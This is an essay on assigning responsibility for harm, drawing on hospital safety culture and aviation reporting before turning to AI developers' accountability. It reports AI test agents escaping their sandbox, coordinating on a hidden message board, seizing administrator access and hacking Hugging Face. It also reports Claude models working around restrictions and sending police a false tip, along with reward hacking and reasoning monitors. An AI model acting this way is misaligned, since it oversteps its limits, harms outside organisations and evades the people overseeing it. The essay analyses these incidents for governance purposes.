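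The psychologist James Reason made the general argument in *Human error* (2000). Many organisations blame accidents on the carelessness or forgetfulness of the last person involved. Reason thinks they should expect errors even from good staff and ask why their defences failed. He points out that the best people often make the worst mistakes, and that the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors whoever is on duty. If a hospital dismisses the nurse who made an error but changes nothing else, the next nurse is likely to make it too.

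Reason compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. An accident usually happens only when the holes in several slices line up. Some holes come from people's slips and violations on the day. Others come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, such as buying look-alike vials or leaving the night shift short of staff. Holes of this second kind can go unnoticed for years, but managers can correct them before anyone gets hurt if they hear about them.

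James Reason cites a study of aircraft maintenance that judged about 90% of quality lapses to be blameless. The share may be different in a hospital, and the other 10% is still a lot to excuse. *Personal accountability in healthcare* (Wachter, 2012) reports that Reason thought a no-blame culture "neither feasible nor desirable", because a blanket amnesty would lack credibility with the workforce. He wanted a just culture, in which people feel safe reporting honest errors but know that the organisation will punish recklessness and similar misconduct.

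### Reporting to an agency that can't punish you

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

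The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to collect such warnings, but it also penalises pilots, and it recognised that this would discourage them from trusting the scheme, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. It therefore asked NASA, the space agency, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how it protects people:

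1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of what happened. The form includes a strip with the sender's name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the account concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached.
3. Otherwise, NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the sender and keeps no copy. Staff also delete anything else that could identify the people involved.
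4. NASA analyses the account and sends any urgent warning to the FAA and others who can act on it.
5. The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way, for example from a controller. It can then investigate and make a finding against the pilot, but a pilot who can prove that they reported the incident in time may escape a fine or suspension.

To escape the penalty, the pilot must have broken the rule inadvertently and sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it. The violation must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Someone who broke a rule on purpose can still report it in confidence, but doesn't escape the penalty.

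By its fiftieth anniversary, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts. Its reports also contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports doesn't show this either. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA called a surge to over 100,000 reports in 2023 a sign of a healthy safety culture, but there may also have been more flights or more incidents to report.

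A reporting system improves safety only if someone acts on the reports. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger plane collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. An expert committee found in the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* that the FAA had not consistently used its safety information to spot emerging hazards, or checked whether its corrective actions worked. The FAA had often corrected breaches of procedure without asking what had allowed them to happen. The committee assessed the FAA's safety management as a whole rather than NASA's reporting system.

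### The better wards reported more errors

Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. She tested this in eight randomly chosen units of two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, counting those that harmed patients and those that could have. Meanwhile, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit.

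Units with better-rated nurse managers had more detected errors, according to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of Edmondson's 1996 paper. The correlation between detected errors and how well the manager coached staff was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Edmondson suspected that staff in these units were more willing to admit mistakes. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. This ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". Managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*.

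Edmondson also separated the errors by how investigators learned of them. Errors known only because someone reported them had a correlation of 0.79 with the manager's coaching. For errors that also showed up in the charts, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. If better-led units had been more careless, they would probably have had more errors of both kinds.

But the study covered only eight units, and a direct measure of willingness to report was only weakly related to the error rate. Edmondson also couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors investigators found, so the study can't show that the open units were safer. It does show that a hospital should be careful about ranking wards by error reports. A ward that reported 30 mix-ups with the vials would look much worse than one that reported a single mix-up, though its pharmacist is the one who can solve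 the problem.

*Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture* notes that health workers stay silent out of fear, but also because they don't believe that reporting will lead to improvement. A promise not to blame anyone won't persuade a nurse to report a problem with the same vials again if three earlier reports changed nothing.

### Rules that people knowingly ignore

In 2009 the doctors Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued that hospitals had taken "no blame" too far. Wachter wrote in The Health Care Blog's *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules* (2009) that staff at most hospitals cleaned their hands only 30% to 70% of the time when they should have. Hospitals called this a system problem, even where there was a gel dispenser every two feet. Wachter's hospital would suspend him for failing to sign his paperwork, but he could go five years without cleaning his hands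 and face no consequences. The airline captain Chesley Sullenberger told him that a pilot who refused to complete a pre-flight checklist would lose his job.

The engineer and lawyer David Marx popularised a way of drawing the line, which sorts unsafe acts into three kinds:

| Kind of act | Example | Marx's response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | A nurse picks up the wrong vial | Console |
| At-risk behaviour | A nurse skips the barcode scan because it has never seemed to matter | Coach |
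| Reckless behaviour | A nurse skips the scan despite knowing that it is seriously dangerous | Punish |

Doctors who don't clean their hands would often fall into the second row, since many don't see the danger at that moment. AHRQ's *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* reports that Wachter and Pronovost would still penalise those who repeatedly fail to clean their hands, mostly by suspending their right to treat patients. They would do this only if the problem is important and there is strong evidence that the practice prevents harm. The hospital must also have taught staff about the practice, made it easy to follow, explained what it will hold them responsible for, and set up a fair way of checking.

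These conditions answer most of Reason's objection, because they rule out punishing people for a badly designed system. It is less clear whether the penalties would work, because Wachter wrote that neither he nor Pronovost had found a hospital that enforced meaningful ones. But relying on doctors to report each other doesn't seem to be enough. In a survey Wachter cites, a third of the doctors who knew of an impaired or incompetent colleague admitted that they hadn't reported them.

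### What blame and its absence did in five hospitals

Aveling, Parker and Dixon‐Woods (2015), in *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety?*, drew on 126 interviews and 664 hours of observation in three English hospitals and two in low-income African countries. They found that individuals were rarely solely responsible for a bad outcome, but that their part in it was rarely negligible either.

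In one African hospital, a very sick baby waited hours for fluids and antibiotics. A junior doctor said first that the parents hadn't brought the drugs, and then that the hospital had run out. A senior doctor found the drugs nearby within minutes. The excuse was believable because the hospital often ran out of supplies, and the junior doctor had stopped looking. At a separate meeting about twins who had died of sepsis after the doctor on duty failed to turn up, the senior doctor refused to blame the system and said "you must do your part".

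Harsh treatment caused harm too. Trainees in the African hospitals feared humiliation and unfair prosecution, and what they wrote in patients' records wasn't always true. Some staff in the English hospitals kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared bullying or damage to their careers. Aveling and colleagues conclude that never holding individuals to account can make failure seem normal, but that sanctions need to be fair and predictable. Their observations show how these problems arise, but can't show how often, or whether patients were safer in hospitals that struck a better balance.

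The case of the junior doctor also shows a weakness in a common test for blame, which is whether someone with similar training would probably have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. The test works well for the mixed-up vials. But if everyone on a ward has given up looking for drugs, another junior doctor would probably have done the same, so by this test none of them is to blame. Thompson rejected the deputy head's excuse for the same reason.

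### Blameless reviews with named repairs

Software engineers can review a failure without blaming anyone and still assign responsibility. After a serious failure, engineers at Google write a "postmortem", a review of what happened and why. Under Google's *Postmortem Culture*, the review should describe what went wrong rather than who caused it, but every repair must have an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a result that others can verify. The guide recommends a single owner for the review and criticises a sample review that lists four.

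Google was retiring a rack of servers when its automated process stopped halfway, so engineers ran it again. The first run had already dealt with the machines on the list to erase, so the list was now empty. The software treated an empty list as having no restrictions, and within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type in the world. Reinstalling them took two days, though few users noticed. Engineers then spent several weeks adding checks, whereas disciplining whoever reran the process would have left the bug in place. When a similar failure happened three years later, it did much less damage, which Google credits to those repairs.

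The repairs are also what most often goes wrong. Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017), in *Postmortem Action Items*, drew on thousands of Google's reviews and found that the most common shortcoming was a lack of follow-up. They warn that a repair without an owner is the least likely to get done. Everyone hopes a colleague will do it, as the nurses do with the phone call about the vaccine fridge. They advise agreeing on the work and a time frame with the owner in advance, tracking what is still open, and having senior leaders review it. Even then, among unfinished repairs, high-priority ones had been open almost as long as trivial ones.

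This suggests a way to settle much of the dispute between Reason's followers and their critics. An organisation can withhold blame for a past error and still give particular people a duty to prevent the next one. The hospital needn't discipline the nurse who picked up the wrong vial, but it can tell the pharmacist to move one of the drugs by Friday and ask someone to check. If the pharmacist ignores the instruction without a good reason, that is a new failure, not an honest slip. Hand washing is like the pharmacist's task, since staff know about the duty beforehand.

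The FAA offers companies similar leniency if they fix the problem. It doesn't penalise those that find their own violations, disclose them and promptly make sure they don't happen again, according to *AC 120-66C* (2020).

The evidence for combining no blame with follow-up is encouraging but limited. Google describes its own practice, without a comparison group, and its engineers can often fix a fault by changing code, which is easier than hiring more nurses. The effects of missing follow-up are easier to see. A nurse manager at an English hospital told Aveling and colleagues that she could write an action plan, but only she would check whether anyone had carried it out.

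Separating blame from repair also may not satisfy injured patients or their families, who may care more about an explanation of what happened than about protecting the next patient. An organisation can give that explanation without punishing anyone. *Grounded accountability in life-and-death high-consequence healthcare settings* describes hospitals that reported errors, explained them face to face, changed how they worked, and disciplined staff in only a few cases.

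### How senior people can abuse a no-blame policy

James Reason noticed that blaming a nurse suits managers because it separates the error from the institution they run. Blaming "the system" can suit them just as well, because a review that stops there doesn't identify who chose the look-alike vials or cut the night shift. For this reason, Aveling and colleagues insist that managers also have personal responsibility and shouldn't be counted as part of the system.

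Blameless language can have the same effect. In an invented exchange in Google's guide, a vice-president says somebody must have known a change was a bad idea, and asks why nobody listened to that person. The guide advises asking the meeting a more general question: whether there were warning signs, and why "we" might have dismissed them. This is kind to a junior engineer who missed something, but it hides the most important fact if a director read a written warning and overruled it.

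The main reason for protecting people doesn't apply to such a director. Often only the nurse knows that she picked up the wrong vial, so the hospital has to offer her protection to find out. A director's decision is usually already in the minutes and emails, and it was deliberate, which would rule out a waiver under the FAA's rules. Directors should have to explain what they knew and why they went ahead, but not every decision that turned out badly deserves punishment. If they expected to be punished for every bad outcome, they would stop putting warnings in writing.

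Power can also determine who benefits from "no blame". Wachter describes American hospitals that disciplined nurses for reckless behaviour but not doctors, who were mostly self-employed and could take their patients elsewhere. Someone other than the managers involved, perhaps an independent overseer of the kind Thompson proposes, therefore needs to decide which acts count as honest errors. Wachter also describes how Jeannette Ives-Erickson, a nursing leader, would ask a nurse after a bad error whether she had done it on purpose. If the nurse said no, Ives-Erickson told her that the fault was Ives-Erickson's, because she was responsible for creating safe systems. Her staff could then judge her by whether she changed anything.

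## Who answers for harm at an AI developer today?

Outsiders who want to hold an AI developer to account can usually reach the company, but they have trouble identifying the people who made the decisions. This problem became pressing in 2026, when AI systems being tested at several frontier AI developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) broke into other organisations' computers.

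### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI directed the attack, and most of it came from a research model that the company never meant to release.

Staff had been getting warnings for about six weeks. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) and Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues' *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026).

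| Date | What staff could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents were reaching the internet against the rules | They let the work continue |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to the message board | On-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 to 7 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store | Security staff removed the access, began rebuilding the store and resumed the tests |
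| 10 to 13 July | Nothing that anyone recognised as an attack on Hugging Face | The tests ran on |
| 19 to 21 July | An alert showed unusual use of internal credentials | They traced the attack to OpenAI's own agents, told Hugging Face and made it public |

By the end of June, staff had come across the message board at least twice. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know it existed. Rebuilding the software store happened to wipe the board, and the agents had a new one by 8 July.

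Some people would see a responsibility gap here. The people who saw the board in May may not have grasped what it meant, and those who restarted the tests in July had not heard of it. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly took a similar view of the engineers, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*

The gap shrinks if we describe the events more narrowly, as Thompson recommends. No one chose to attack Hugging Face, but somebody decided on 27 June that the test could go on, and somebody approved the restart in July. Somebody could also have had these tests monitored by software that reads the models' written reasoning, as many of the company's training runs already were. OpenAI later concluded that its current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

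Nguyen and colleagues argue that calling the agents "rogue" helps the company, because it leads investigators to study the model's behaviour when they should be studying managers' decisions. Their claim that whatever a model does is simply the result of human decisions is too simple, since training can produce conduct that nobody chose. OpenAI found, for example, that it had accidentally rewarded some of the cheating that the agents later took further. But an engineer who restarts a machine after two warnings is still responsible if it then does something new, so the advice to investigators still holds.

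### What OpenAI explained, and what it left out

According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The company wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying blog post, it wrote "should" instead of "could", which comes closer to admitting that someone failed. The post refers to people only as teams, leaders and responders, and lists its author as "OpenAI".

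Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published 91 pages of their own on the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the observation in May, the decision of 27 June and the first response on 5 July. Nguyen and colleagues add that METR acknowledged that it had not assessed the safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation. So the outside groups examined the agents' conduct down to the reasoning behind individual messages, but not most of the human decisions. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, oversaw the company's internal review, as OpenAI (2026) announced in July.

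Leaving out the names of on-call staff is defensible, because a person who made an honest misjudgement late at night and reported it afterwards is like the nurse who picked up the wrong vial. The argument for anonymity is much weaker for whoever set the rules of the tests. OpenAI deliberately ran them with fewer safeguards than the public versions of its models have, and senior people could explain that policy without needing protection.

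OpenAI promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. Under a new rule for the most serious alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff needed a reason to stop. The post doesn't give an owner or a deadline for most of these changes, though OpenAI may well track both internally.

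The three names that did become public belonged to safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Korbak says the company told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, says OpenAI told her it was for accessing an executive's email, which the company had given her access to for recruiting. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on handling information, and has repeatedly denied punishing them for speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

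OpenAI hasn't published its specific reasons, so outsiders can't judge who is right. The effect on colleagues may be the same either way. In a joint letter, the three wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals were making current employees afraid to speak. News of a message board failed to reach the people at the company who needed it, so even a mistaken belief that talking is dangerous could do harm there.

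### What California wants, and from whom

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group and the non-profit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also lists "Does 1-100", placeholders for defendants whom the state may identify later. The complaint names no individuals, but the placeholders leave room to add them.

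Bonta accuses OpenAI of endangering the public and misleading people about how safely it tests its models. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state also wants OpenAI to repay money that people lost, and seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

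The penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of these as one violation, a defendant would owe about $200,000. If it instead counted each person misled by OpenAI's assurances, and there were a million of them, a defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Either way, the company or the non-profit would pay. The non-profit's money would otherwise have gone to charitable work, so some of the cost could fall on people even further from the decisions than Boeing's shareholders were.

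An order to change how OpenAI runs its tests might do more than the penalties, particularly if an independent monitor checked that the company complied. In the research on corporate settlements, companies broke fewer rules while an outside monitor watched them.

The complaint blames the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development". Like blaming a rogue agent, this doesn't identify who decided to resume the tests. But a lawsuit gives the state stronger means of finding out, because lawyers can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his earlier subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI says it has dealt with his office constructively.

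The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of it only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its own alert on 19 July led staff to discover their company's connection to the attack a day later. They then notified Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in on 16 July. If OpenAI is right, its monitoring did detect the problem, but about a week late.

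OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar incidents in the following weeks, in which their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Sabin. But most of the complaint concerns OpenAI's own conduct, including the warnings it missed, the assurances it gave and the information it allegedly withheld. Saying that any lab would have had the same trouble resembles the excuse Thompson rejects, that any deputy head would have signed the school trip plan.

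A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states are also investigating, according to Nguyen and colleagues. They point out that almost all of the public record comes from four sources, two of them OpenAI's own. That may explain some confusion among the investigators. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, fifteen states have demanded answers because OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. The model was in fact an internal one that escaped.

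OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem, and later as a case of models using unacceptable means to solve hard tasks. How the company classifies an event affects who is responsible for it. Security staff treated the trouble of early July as a break-in, so they closed the route the agents had used. Why the agents were working together was more naturally a question for the people who train them.

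### Anthropic and the false tip

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 records of its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude had got into the live systems of real organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its July cases to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet.

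When two organisations run a test together, each can easily assume that the other has checked the connection. The bank TSB had a similar problem with its IT supplier, but British regulators could look up which executive was in charge of the relationship. No equivalent public record exists for an AI developer and the firms that test its models.

A second set of disclosures came on 9 October. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

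In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic said the model's task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The police called the delay unacceptable and pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

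The tip did little damage because, by luck, it was marked as spam. The decision behind it would have been the same if a detective had spent a week on the tip. Anthropic's explanation covers what the model was doing, but not who approved letting it act on live websites that strangers depend on, or what that person considered beforehand.

Both companies described a fault in how they had set up their tests, changed the set-up and accepted responsibility as companies. To its credit, Anthropic looked for its own cases, though only after OpenAI's became public. Suspending internet access also protects outsiders without anyone having to identify who made the original mistake, at least until the company restores access. It will then matter who approves that decision.

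### Who can stop a release?

The largest developers have published safety frameworks, which are rules for how to test models for dangerous capabilities and decide whether to release them. The frameworks differ in how easily an outsider could identify the person who made a release decision.

Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can delay or halt a release. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair in 2024.

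When Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, before California sued, he signed a binding agreement that requires that internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The state can therefore enforce that agreement against the company, as well as the general laws it is now using.

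The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to decide together whether the safeguards were good enough, after asking for comments from staff and, on important questions, from outside experts. They then shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust elects some of the company's directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024.

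This is close to having a named decision owner, an identified person who has authority over a decision and must answer for it afterwards. But Kaplan is also the company's chief science officer, so he helps run the research that produces the models he checks. An officer with no part in that research would be more independent but might understand the models less, a difficulty Thompson raised about overseers in general.

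Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, relies on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, "appropriate" corporate bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, review and approve the plan for a model that reaches a dangerous capability level. A council can weigh evidence from several fields, but outsiders learn only that a council approved the model, and perhaps not which one.

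Outside experts can't stop a release at most developers. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, they can ask, warn or publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees as a first step, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. This should help evaluators see problems earlier, but it doesn't give them a veto. The three people OpenAI dismissed feared that their case would become a reason to give outside auditors less access. OpenAI says it has not abandoned its safety commitment.

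A bigger weakness is that these procedures concentrate on releases, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened long before any release. The model that broke in was for internal use, and OpenAI was running the tests partly to work out what safeguards its models would need. There was no release for the chief executive to approve or the committee to halt. The people who could have prevented the attack were those who set the rules for internal tests, the on-call staff in June and the managers of the July response.

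The OpenAI framework does apply some rules before launch. If a model reaches the highest level of danger, called Critical, the company must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model. OpenAI wrote in August that its coming Astra models might have Critical capabilities in hacking, and it now requires software to monitor their reasoning whenever they can use tools. It also held back its largest planned training run. Internal decisions like these can matter as much as a launch, but the public seldom knows about them.

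### Do the laws bind a company or a person?

Each of the main instruments that deal specifically with frontier AI puts its duties on the company.

| Instrument | State in early December 2026 | Whom it binds | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The company | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The company | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
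| EU code of practice on general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the binding AI Act | The company, which must divide up the duties internally | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The companies that signed | None in law |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | The company | Liability to people its models harm, if it passes |

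California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. As enacted in 2025, the law counts a loss of control as such an incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a substantially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore lose control of its agents many times without having to report most of the cases under this law. The caption of Bonta's complaint cites California's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

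SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing employees who work on safety incidents for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, their managers or colleagues who can investigate it. The list does not include outside research groups like METR, so the law might not protect an employee who reports a danger to one.

New York's law imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required each developer to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, the closest any American state has come to the British approach for banks. The governor then negotiated changes that made the law more like California's.

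The EU code of practice goes furthest in dividing responsibility inside a company. Its signatories, who include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commit to assigning four jobs: overseeing the management of severe risks, owning those risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking independently that it is sound. The executive in charge of monitoring must not also run the research or products that create the risk. Signatories describe these arrangements to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator could find out who had each job.

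The code does not go as far as the British rules, under which regulators fined Carlos Abarca personally for not checking TSB's supplier properly. If an executive at an AI developer neglected a job under the code, the AI Office could pursue only the company. Other executives would know whose job it was, and the board could act on that, but no regulator could fine the person or bar them from similar posts.

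The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits companies to internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight of safety. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A company that missed a date would be embarrassed but would not break the law. The auditors will start work a month before the minimum standards exist, so the first audits may depend heavily on what each company decides to show them.

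Congress has three main proposals before it, and none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes them:

- The revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department but set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

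Only the last of these would deal directly with a case like Hugging Face's. It would give the victim a claim against the developer for what its agents did, whereas victims today have to rely on general law. It would also put someone on site during the tests. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and its duties would still fall on the developer.

Giorgos Tsetis, an investor in Anthropic and other AI companies, thinks someone should be personally accountable for AI. In Tsetis (2026), *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, he recalls running a company that sold hair-growth supplements and knowing that he was legally responsible if they hurt anyone. He says this kept him awake at night, and that it was a good thing. We can't tell from his account how much safer this made his products, but he is right about the legal contrast with AI.

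American food and drug law has long allowed executives to be held personally liable. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, after inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. Park had not put the food at risk himself, and he had told subordinates to deal with it. He was guilty because he had the authority to prevent the violation and had not done so. He was fined $250, a minor penalty compared with the criminal conviction.

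Tsetis also notes that an AI executive who misstates revenue to investors can be personally responsible. This now applies to executives at Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Its chief executive and chief financial officer will have to certify its accounts under the rule Congress passed after Enron collapsed. No American law yet requires anyone to sign a similar statement about a model's safety.

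### Suits that name executives

Ordinary law already lets a plaintiff sue an executive who personally took part in a wrong, and some plaintiffs are trying, so Tsetis goes too far in writing that nothing holds the people at the top personally accountable. In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, Florida's attorney general sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman, accusing them of releasing a product that they knew could harm consumers, according to Smalley.

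In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. They alleged that Altman had rushed out a new version of the model despite objections from safety staff.

A plaintiff can name a chief executive in a lawsuit, but holding the top job is not normally enough to make someone liable for a company's wrongs. The plaintiff has to prove what the executive personally knew, ordered or approved, which requires records of individual decisions. A plaintiff with only OpenAI's published account of July 2026 would know the dates and teams involved, but not whom to question about the decision of 27 June.

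Naming only the best-known person is also risky. Altman may have had nothing to do with an on-call decision in June, just as many of Boeing's shareholders had nothing to do with its flight-control software. He would be a more sensible defendant over a policy he approved, such as how many safeguards to apply to internal tests or how quickly to launch a product. California's placeholders would let the state wait until it knows which people each complaint concerns.

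### What settlements have settled so far

Many cases are likely to end in a settlement before anyone finds out who answers for the harm. The largest settlement so far was about pirated books rather than safety. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, because it had downloaded pirated copies. It also agreed to destroy the files. Investors had valued the company at $183 billion earlier that month, so the settlement cost less than 1% of its value. The case was against the company, and no executive had to pay.

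In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after talking with one of its chatbots for months. She also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms.

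The company made its most important change before the settlement. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The settlement can't have caused that, but the threat of a trial may have, along with pressure from regulators and the press. Because there was no trial, a jury never heard the founders explain what they had known about the risks to children, or who had decided to let children use the product.

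## How should an AI developer assign responsibility?

Without a trial, the public may never learn who decided to let children talk to Character.AI's chatbots. A developer could settle such questions in advance by recording who makes each important decision and why. Other proposals would strengthen the company's internal checks, or change who must pay when its models cause harm.

### A named owner, a critic and a supervisor

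Rosenbacke and colleagues think that control over AI depends on people who can notice a serious problem, challenge a decision, stop the system and undo what it did, and who have something to lose if they don't. They want every consequential decision to have a named owner, and a record that the developer writes before acting on it. The record would state:

- who supplied the evidence
- who challenged the decision, and what they said
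- who made the decision
- whether anyone could still stop or reverse it

The developer would later add the outcome to the record. An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that named the owner but not the critics, so that junior staff could object safely. A release is the last of many decisions, so the records would also cover earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. Under this system, OpenAI would have had a record of who let its test continue on 27 June, and why.

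After serious harm, or signs that the process had failed, a public review would judge the owner's decision rather than its outcome. It would check whether the owner had disclosed the evidence, admitted what was uncertain, answered warnings in writing and refrained from retaliating against critics. Judging outcomes would reward owners for avoiding anything difficult, much as a surgeon can protect a good record by turning away very ill patients.

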